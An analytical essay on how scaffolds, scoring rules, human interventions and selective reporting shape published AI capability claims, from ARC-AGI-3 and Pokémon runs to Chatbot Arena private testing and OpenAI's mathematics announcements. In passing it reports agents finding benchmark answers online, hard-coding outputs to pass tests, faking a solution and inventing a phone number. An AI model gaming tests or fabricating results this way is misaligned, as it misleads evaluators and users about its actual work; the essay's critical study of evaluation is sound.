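In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction,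 which summarises a history that has grown too long. The model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI made this change because it had seen a low score, but it said so and published both figures. It also had a good argument that part of the failure was spurious, since its own products keep the reasoning and use compaction. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly. OpenAI mentions that a surprisingly low score had previously led it to a similar discovery on another benchmark, which fits the tendency to look for faults mainly after disappointing results.

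The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new figure of 38.3% was higher than the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores were measured under different conditions, because Opus 5's came from the official scaffold and from games that ARC Prize keeps private. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

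ARC Prize now tests models in both ways. Under its testing policy, the standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second scaffold, the "Provider Adapter", uses the provider's own features for managing a long history, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize commits to reporting the two separately and labelling each result. Extra tools such as code execution are off unless the published configuration includes them, and every score comes from a single run.

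The first model with results for both was GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
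| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scaffold was worth about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. It also changed how much other settings mattered: reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard scaffold and almost none in the adapted one. Higher spending can't explain the gap, because the adapted scaffold was cheaper at every level. (All twelve runs cost more than $17,000, although the testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run.)

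With two scaffolds and six levels of effort, a company has twelve scores to choose from. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that an advance copy of OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the second is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one result to the other. OpenAI said adjustments between draft and publication were normal. The difference is much smaller than the gap between scaffolds, and with one run per setting it could be due to chance.

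The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly reports the 62.7% beside the 99.9%, but its title understates the model's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and reached only 38.3%, though on different games. In the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the first perfect result on the benchmark. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it used a provider adapter. In the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The score with the adapter can't go any higher, so only the standard scaffold still shows progress, and the score there has risen almost 8 points since September.

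Both scores are genuine, but they support different claims. The 100% is good evidence that the model can solve these games when it has features that OpenAI's customers also have. The 70.3% is better for comparing it with models from other companies. Comparing one kind of score with the other can mislead readers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the scaffold, and gives GPT-5.6 7.78% and GPT-6 99.95%. That looks like a rise of 92 points between models released two months apart, but the rise was 55 points in the standard scaffold alone.

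ARC Prize's result probably differs from METR's near-tie because of what the weaker scaffold lacked. METR compared scaffolds that were all adequate for the work but differed in refinement. ARC Prize's standard scaffold removes the model's earlier reasoning, which matters a great deal in a game that the player has to learn by trial and error. If so, a developer gains most from a new scaffold when the old one was blocking the agent, which is also when the change is easiest to justify.

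### Scoring the same runs differently

A developer can change the scoring rule without rerunning the experiment. In the Pokémon Emerald results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-editing scaffold can accurately be described as almost useless if success means reaching milestones (100% against 98%), or as very useful if success means reaching them at a lower cost (about 40% less).

Kapoor and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared models by accuracy and by how many dollars or tokens they used. A model was on the "Pareto frontier" if, roughly, no other tested model was more accurate while using the same amount or less. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when they measured dollars, and in three when they measured tokens for the same runs. A ranking by dollar cost can also change when prices do, even if the agents behave the same way. The price of OpenAI's o3,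 for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

Formatting rules can affect scores as much as the choice of measure. Under the rules of AssistantBench, which tests research on the web, agents should return an empty answer if they can't find the information. One scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents then explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. A developer who fixed this would correct a real fault but would also raise the scores of the models that abstained most often.

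The hardest scoring decision is how to treat runs in which the agent cheated. On AssistantBench, the leaderboard team found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, it found agents that hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. A grader that checks only the final output would count these as successes. METR had a language model scan every run in its scaffold comparison for cheating, and a person then reviewed the runs the model flagged.

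Once a tester has found the cheating, they can score it in at least three ways. Suppose that an agent succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, cheats in 10 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 56% if the tester drops those runs. The first figure gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. The second may be too low as a measure of ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. The third is fair only if the tasks on which it cheated were about as hard as the rest, and agents may well cheat more on hard ones. Testers can avoid choosing by publishing all three figures. If they instead pick a rule after seeing the totals, they can change the reported rate by up to 10 points.

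### Possible effects and actual choices

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the conditions and published the results from all of them, so the studies can measure how a scaffold or scoring rule affects a score. For the same reason, they reveal little about developers, who try one version after another and usually publish the last. A 36-point gap between two scaffolds doesn't show whether a company used the better one from the beginning or switched to it after poor results.

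Publishing an evaluation's code isn't enough either. Vaccaro argues that other people can then run the final version and get the same number, but can't see which prompts, models and settings came before it. OpenAI's account of its July experiment is unusual. Readers know that the company got a low score before it changed the settings, but only because it chose to tell them.

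## Reports of long single runs in which people stepped in

Some teams tell readers what they changed partway through, mostly in accounts of single runs that lasted days or weeks. These runs are too expensive to repeat whenever something breaks, so people step in to keep them going. Readers then have to judge how much the help affected the result.

### Gemini Plays Pokémon

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer unconnected with Google, began a live stream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. Zhang planned to keep building the scaffold during the run until it could get the model through the whole game. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, describes one addition to the scaffold, made for Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game with four boulder-pushing puzzles. The agent solved two of them alone but made slow progress on the others,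 so Zhang added a helper, another copy of Gemini with a prompt about how boulders move. The agent finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours.

When viewers asked whether this was cheating, Zhang replied that the interventions improved the agent's general reasoning, adding "I don't give specific hints", as quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang acknowledges one exception, a hint to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The main help came in other forms, such as the boulder helper. It contained no solutions, but Zhang added it for one kind of puzzle after watching the agent struggle with it. A repair aimed at the place where an agent is stuck can help more than several planned in advance.

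Zhang began the second run on 17 May, intending it as a clean test of the finished scaffold. On 22 May Zhang abandoned it and started again, because a similar stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, had just relaunched with Claude 4 and viewers wanted to watch the two side by side. That reason is unrelated to the agent's performance, so the restart was probably not outcome-dependent. Still, Google's account dates the run from 22 May and omits the abandoned attempt. Zhang also mentions "minor harness improvements" at the restart but rules out any changes to prompts or tools, so it's unclear what changed.

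Zhang decided before this run that nobody would intervene unless a limitation of the system left the agent completely stuck, which might take weeks to establish. In that case Zhang would fix the fault and start over. Under this rule, any run that finishes has had no help. It has also never got completely stuck, so readers need to know how many runs came before it.

The agent finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run. It is tempting to credit the scaffold, but other things changed too:

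| What differed | First run | Second run | Likely effect on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Zhang changed it as problems arose | Fixed, with every tool available from the start | Faster |
| Model | A version from March 2025 | A version from May 2025 | Probably faster |
| Prompt | No instruction to ignore prior knowledge | Play as a newcomer and ignore prior knowledge of the game | Unclear |
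| Route | Avoided the Seafoam Islands | Went through them | Slower |

The new prompt was a response to the agent confusing the original game with a later remake. In the original, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine, but in the remake the guard wants tea. The agent spent many hours looking for tea that didn't exist. Google thinks the prompt prevented some errors of this kind but may have hurt the agent where its knowledge was correct. The route also slowed the second run, since it went through the Seafoam Islands, which are optional and which Google considers probably the hardest dungeon in the game. If both runs had taken the same route, the second might have taken less than half as long as the first.

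Luck also matters when each setup is run only once. The agent needed 17 attempts to get through an area called the Safari Zone in the first run and 5 in the second, and nobody knows how much that number would vary between runs with the same setup. To separate the causes, Zhang would have had to run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one, several times each, with every run taking hundreds of hours.

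Leaving an agent alone can also be informative. At one point the agent walked onto a square that it could leave only by pressing buttons faster than the scaffold allowed. Nobody moved the character by hand, though most testers would have called this a spurious failure and done so. After four hours, the agent thought of using a move that flies the player to another town. Stepping in would have been reasonable, but it would have hidden one of the better pieces of evidence that the model can solve new problems.

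Google labels the 813 hours as a development run, and Zhang asks readers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark", so none of this was goalpost shifting. But the two times could mislead readers if someone repeats them without those labels. Zhang's later *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a head-to-head race between two models, which is a better way to compare them than setting a new run against an old one.

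Agents now play Pokémon with much less help. Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 showcased a run that used only screenshots. Qingze Hu, in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, describes replicating it with a scaffold that gives the model one screenshot per turn, its own notes and the buttons. Hu then decided that the note-taking rule still spared the model some thinking, and changed it. Hu made the change between two runs and compared them, so conditions stayed the same throughout each run.

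### The iPhone app

In their App Store test, Kapoor and colleagues expected to intervene. They told the agent that it could ask for help and that some requests, such as having a person solve a CAPTCHA, were fine, but that they would judge it on the number of unnecessary ones. Of the five interventions, they counted only the one over login details against the agent. Another involved a step that no agent could have done, because Apple deliberately stops software from clicking on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor approval.

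Their summary therefore describes an agent that made "just two errors, one of which required manual intervention". A less sympathetic writer could say that people had to rescue the agent five times in ten days. Both descriptions are true, and they differ only in how they classify the interventions.

The OpenClaw crash is the hardest case to classify. A customer who used the same model and scaffold would have had the same crash, so it should count as a failure when the claim is about how reliably this agent publishes apps. It shouldn't count as one when the claim is only that a model like this *can* publish an app, since a person can restart a program in seconds.

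The intervention count also depends on how closely people were watching. The team checked on the agent once a day and found the invented phone number only when it later reviewed the logs. If someone had noticed in time and supplied a real number, the team would have had to report a second avoidable intervention. So the agent looked more autonomous partly because nobody caught its mistake. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that it may have made up the number because they had told it about the evaluation. If the agent expected to lose marks for asking for help, it had a reason to guess.

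The one avoidable intervention was minor. A team member suggested that the agent reuse its existing login details. The agent briefly searched its memory but didn't try to sign in, then found an access key that let it resume checking on Apple's review. By then it had apparently built and submitted the app. The claim that an agent can get an app into the App Store with little help therefore holds however one counts the interventions.

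### Help for agents that failed anyway

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the same group (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model expects. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use and further credits for computing. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper as a conference submission.

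Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimates were a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" and a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original authors. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. In fact, the agents did the engineering well and produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

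The predictions make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. They didn't commit the team to a procedure, however, and the team made three changes along the way:

- OpenClaw had a bug that crashed the session when it handled Claude's reasoning. The team added a fix that reset the session and pointed the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and each reset cost the agent some of what it had in its working memory.
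- The agents handed in drafts that they themselves rated as weak rejects, with a list of what they would do with more time. The team gave them another 24 hours.
- The drafts were nearly unreadable, so the team asked the agents to rewrite them more accessibly.

The team extended the original deadline of 120 hours, or five days, because of a result it had seen. The body of the paper explains this, but the abstract mentions only that the agents had "six days", as though that had been the limit all along. This does little harm because the agents failed, but it would have been a serious fault if they had succeeded.

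A failure is stronger evidence that an agent lacks research ability when people helped it, because help removes most of the other explanations, such as bugs and deadlines. Suppose that an agent with the ability would fail 50% of the time without help and 20% with it, while an agent without the ability would fail 95% of the time without help and 90% with it. The agent that lacks the ability is then 1.9 times as likely to fail as the other when neither gets help (0.95 / 0.5), and 4.5 times as likely when both do (0.9 / 0.2).

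This argument holds only if the help didn't hurt the agents' results. The extension clearly didn't, since one agent used it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and the other produced another draft, which it rated a weak reject. It is less certain that the rewrite did no harm, because an agent can damage a paper by revising it. However, the reviewers' main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning. The bug fix helped compared with a session that kept crashing, but the agents still did worse than they might have in a scaffold without the bug. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the run with 14 resets and the run with 5 went wrong in much the same way.

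The pilot runs also gave the agents an advantage. The team had already tried both research questions with the model's reasoning turned off, and it used what went wrong to improve the scaffold. It allowed only changes that would apply to machine-learning research in general, but it was still tuning the scaffold on the questions it later scored. If the reviewers had accepted the papers, a critic could fairly have asked for a test on a new question.

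The team had some reason to be pleased by a failure, because some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, as the paper discloses. All three changes gave the agents a better chance, which counts in the team's favour. But the team had plenty of discretion elsewhere. It chose the two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The team was also more flexible about time than money. It had given an extra day to agents that handed in weak drafts with hours to spare. When it repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, but the team gave it no extra money.

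The work's public summary is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The title rules out this ability for agents in general, but two questions can't establish that. The summary's text is more careful and describes the findings as tentative.

### A compiler and a browser without an agreed target

In two software projects from early 2026, people argued more about what the agents had been trying to achieve than about the human help they received. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that depended on no other software and could compile the Linux kernel. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, at a cost of just under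 $20,000.

Carlini presents this as work "without active human intervention", though the post's subtitle says Anthropic "(mostly) walked away". InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), also qualifies the claim. Carlini intervened by changing the tests around the agents. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so Carlini set up stricter automatic checks on each change. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler, so that each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

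The agents still found and fixed the bugs, but Carlini came up with the clever idea for dividing up the problem that had stopped them. Counting interventions in the compiler's code would miss this.

The compiler partly met Carlini's original request. It builds a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but for one of them it needs GCC to compile the code for an early stage of startup. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Carlini lists these shortcomings in the same post as the result.

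Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that users complained the compiler failed on "hello world", one of the simplest programs, while Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, was generally impressed by it. Kapoor and colleagues think such disagreements arose because the project didn't make clear what it was measuring. The compiler is impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-defined task, but much less so as software for people to use.

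Their criticism fits the browser better. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in January 2026 that its agents had spent nearly a week building a web browser "from scratch". Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the purpose was to test a way of coordinating hundreds of agents. In an earlier scheme, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, and twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three. When Cursor loosened the rules for claiming tasks, the agents avoided difficult ones. The version that worked had some agents plan and others carry out the plans.

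Nobody steered the final FastRender run. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison quotes Lin as saying that once the agents have their instructions, "The only thing you can do is stop it". But people could change the scaffold and start again, and Lin describes developing the browser and the scaffold together, using the browser to measure whether the scaffold was improving. A run can therefore be free of intervention even though earlier runs that went badly did much to shape its design. Lin openly discusses the failed schemes but doesn't say how many runs there were.

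A critical post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), objected that Cursor had supplied no build instructions, working version or reproducible demonstration. The critic asked only for a program that would compile and open a basic web page. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and with JavaScript switched off. That answered part of the objection, but it doesn't show what state the code was in when Cursor made its announcement.

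Nobody had written a rule for deciding whether the agents built the browser from scratch. They used existing libraries for some page layouts and for running JavaScript. Lin told Willison that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves, but that the instructions never specified which. Lin also said that Cursor never meant the browser to be usable. This is consistent with the original post, which describes a test of the agents. But Cursor hadn't written down what would count as success, so an outsider can't tell whether Lin was honestly clarifying the goal or lowering it afterward.

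When developers don't set a target, critics can also choose their own. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees. The company sells this kind of analysis, and it acknowledges that Cursor presented the browser as an experiment. The score is useful to anyone who might maintain such code, but it has little bearing on whether hundreds of agents can work together for a week.

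### Six restarts in Minecraft

Google DeepMind's Minecraft run had a much clearer target. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a newly generated world and the single aim of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. This was "the only criterion" in the instructions, and the agents could use any method within the rules of survival mode. They wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Researchers could pause or stop the run but didn't intervene.

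The game server restarted six times, which paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. The server saved the world every five minutes and went back to the latest save after a failure. People can greatly raise an agent's chances by restoring a save whenever it makes a mistake. Here a server fault caused the restarts, and all six could have undone at most about half an hour of play, which is unlikely to have decided the outcome of a 27-hour run.

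The agents had far more chances to retry within the game. Their characters died 605 times, and the dragon killed them 69 times before they won. Dead players come back to life in survival mode, so the rules set beforehand allowed this. In a mode where death is final, the same play would have failed long before the agents reached the dragon. A "single run" can therefore contain hundreds of retries, so a report needs to state what happens after a mistake as well as how often anyone restarted the run.

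Faldor and colleagues also disclose that this was the first launch they tried. They are easier to challenge on their claim that this was, to their knowledge, the first time AI agents completed the game autonomously using only a standard software library and no tools written specially for the game. They cite an earlier project in which Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon at a higher difficulty level, using 37 tools for playing Minecraft. The distinction is real, because those tools do some of the playing for the agent. But a team that learns of an earlier success can nearly always find a condition that makes its own result the first, and readers can't tell whether the team chose the condition before or after it learned of that success.

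### The argument for letting people step in

Forbidding interventions would avoid these complications, but Kapoor and colleagues argue against it when the purpose is to find the upper limit of what agents can do. An average over hundreds of tasks shows how agents usually perform, but it can hide what they can achieve with enough money and a little support. An agent that could do a week's work may fail in the first hour because it can't get past a CAPTCHA. If a person solves the CAPTCHA, testers can still measure the ability they set out to measure.

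The argument is strongest for early warnings. Someone who wanted to flood the App Store with spam would willingly solve a few CAPTCHAs and need to set up the system only once. A test that forbade such help would underestimate the threat. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before they published it, which made sense even though the agent had needed some help.

Their conditions are that testers specify what help they will allow and record when, why and how anyone steps in. Publishing the logs then lets outsiders classify the interventions for themselves. The team also recommends pilot runs, so that testers can fix faults before the run that counts. Late repairs are harder for benchmarks, because changing a task means retesting all the older models. The team's list omits one necessary condition, that testers decide before a run begins whether it is a pilot, since otherwise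 they could relabel any failure as practice.

The argument's weak point is that someone has to decide which failures are incidental, usually just after seeing one. Stopping too early is one example. Kirgis and colleagues treated it as a real weakness when their agents declared the work finished with more than half the budget unspent. They also mention a benchmark called PostTrainBench where, according to a note beside GPT-5.5's result, a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. In their own follow-up with Codex, they had the scaffold handle the problem, using a program that restarted the agent automatically. Any of these approaches can be right for a particular question, but the resulting scores don't mean the same thing.

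Kapoor and colleagues concede that it is hard to separate an agent's performance from the help it received. One way around this is to run the test both with and without help. They describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and faked a solution, but one succeeded with guidance from people. Reporting the two rounds separately shows readers the upper limit of what an agent can do and keeps them from mistaking it for what the agent does unaided.

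### What one run can support

One successful run shows that an agent can do the task with the help it had, and roughly how much the run cost. It is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%.

Even this assumes that the team launched the agent only once. If it launched ten runs and reported the one that worked, the success would rule out only success rates below about 0.5%, because ten runs at that rate produce at least one success about 5% of the time. Faldor and colleagues write that theirs was the first launch, which makes their evidence about ten times as strong as it would be if nine failures had come before it. Lin's week-long browser run comes with no such statement.

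A single failure is equally weak statistical evidence, since it rules out only success rates above 95%. The case against the research agents rests more on the logs than on the two rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found similar mistakes in the logs of all five of their runs, including the pilots and the repeat with a different model.

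## Selection in published capability claims

Published capability claims usually give a score or a list of successes and leave out earlier attempts. Readers sometimes learn about these attempts because the developer discloses them, someone leaks them, or outsiders repeat the test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such scores, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

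Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models that companies were testing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

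The site published scores only for publicly available models, so a company could test many variants and release whichever did best. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the company with 27 variants released one model, which ranked second.

It's unclear how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. By the same calculation as for the best of ten scaffolds, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

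"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test in which two identical copies of a model were submitted to Chatbot Arena without the operators' knowledge. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. If scores are that noisy, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 21 points too high.

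Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show their model less often than others. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrarily chosen variance. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote. That is compatible with the test of identical copies, because more votes make each score less noisy.

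LMArena is probably right that luck adds little, but a company's variants can also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two final candidates for another Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably a real difference, which would persist with new votes. LMArena considers selecting the better variant a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

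That's a fair answer for someone choosing between two released models. It's a weaker defence of the ranking as a measure of general quality, because a company with 27 candidates can pick the one that best suits the site's voters. Private testing also gives companies more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected more than tripled.

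The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena replies that every provider had the same access under rules it published in March 2024. But LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules weren't clear on this point.

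The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model that a company tested privately has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. This goes further than LMArena's original promise, which applied only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. If Arena pools the old votes with the new ones, a score inflated by luck over 1,000 pre-release votes would still keep a third of that bias after 2,000 new votes.

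Singh and colleagues had most wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena did neither. Providers can still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a model partway through. Arena's new rule therefore reduces the effect of luck on a published score, but readers still aren't told how many variants the company tried.

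### How many problems did OpenAI try?

A list of solved problems has the same gap if the developer doesn't say how many it tried. OpenAI made three mathematical announcements in 2026 that differed greatly in this respect.

In February, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians chose as a test for AI, and published every attempt. It thought at least five were probably correct. It had initially thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

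If OpenAI's assessment is right, readers can therefore calculate a success rate of at least 50% on problems that OpenAI didn't choose. But they can't tell how much of that success was due to the models, because people interacted with the models during the work, and OpenAI published examples that "aim to simulate" those interactions rather than the logs.

The second announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came out around the beginning of August and presented results from an internal version of Astra. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous account on a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%.

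Readers also can't calculate the cost of the search without the number of failures. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to be the price of each solution, but the figure covers only the successes whether it is a total or a price per solution. If the rumour were true and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole search would have cost fifty times as much as the successes.

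On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

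Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, calculate that OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. So the model made progress on about 9% of the problems and, by OpenAI's count, fully solved about 6%. These figures support some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Does the disclosure support it? |
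|---|---|
| The model can prove a particular theorem. | Yes, if a computer has checked the proof. The other 4,000 problems are irrelevant. |
| The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it got. | Yes. |
| The model can make progress on 9% of open problems. | No. The rate depends on which problems OpenAI gave it. |
| The model is better at mathematics than a rival's. | No. The rival would need the same problems under the same conditions. |
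| The remaining 3,600 or so problems are beyond the model. | No. It might solve some of them with more tries or more time. |

The choice of problems can change the rate enormously. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had reported a 45% rate in an earlier announcement. A harder or less carefully selected set of problems could explain the whole drop from that rate, so the drop is not good evidence that the model had become worse.

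The 9% is also a rate per problem, which equals the rate per attempt only if the model had one try at each. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests that people didn't coach the model towards those results, but the model could still have had several tries at each problem, because a tester can send the same prompt many times.

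OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, reports that a result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failures took as long, the model spent about 12,000 hours on all 4,000 problems, or 32 hours for each one on which it made progress. The true figure could be lower if the model stopped sooner on the failures, or higher if it ran longer on them.

These averages don't describe the most striking result, a 199-page proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI says the proof did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours. It would therefore be wrong to cite it as an example of what the model does with one prompt and three hours.

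OpenAI published its prompts, and summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten results. For the other 362, readers can check the mathematics but not whether the prompt contained a useful hint. They also can't test this by running the model on the problems again, because OpenAI hasn't released it.

### Choosing which papers to submit

Developers can also select among several outputs for the same task. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) did this openly in *The AI Scientist-v2*, which tested a system that produces machine-learning papers, from first idea to finished manuscript.

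The system proposed about twenty ideas. The team then changed the prompt to encourage more practical topics, got about twenty more, and chose three from the combined list. The system worked through each idea several times from different random starting points, writing a complete manuscript each time. The team read the manuscripts, picked the best one for each idea, and submitted the three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

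One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. The team withdrew the first paper, as it had agreed with the organisers in advance.

Yamada and colleagues explain that they wanted to know whether the system could produce "at least one paper" that would survive peer review, not how often. Their selection doesn't undermine the claim that it could, but the result doesn't mean that the system succeeds a third of the time. Readers can't calculate the true rate because the paper doesn't give the number of manuscripts per idea. If there were five per idea, the accepted paper was one of fifteen, and reviewers never saw twelve of them.

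The team's description of the papers as "fully autonomous" is more debatable. Nobody edited the code, results or text, and Yamada and colleagues compare their own role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. But a researcher also has to recognise which results are worth publishing, and here people did that. The team acknowledges that it could have avoided this final selection by sending every manuscript to reviewers, but it didn't want to. Sending them all would also have produced a success rate, though it would have taken much more of the reviewers' time.

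Acceptance was also a fairly lenient criterion. Yamada and colleagues note that workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions. They also report that they checked the accepted paper's code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, and that they considered none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

### When a retest gives a lower score

Outsiders can test a model once its developer has released it. If their score is lower than the developer's, that doesn't necessarily mean the developer moved the goalposts, as OpenAI's o3 shows. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, and that every model then available scored below 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about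 10%.

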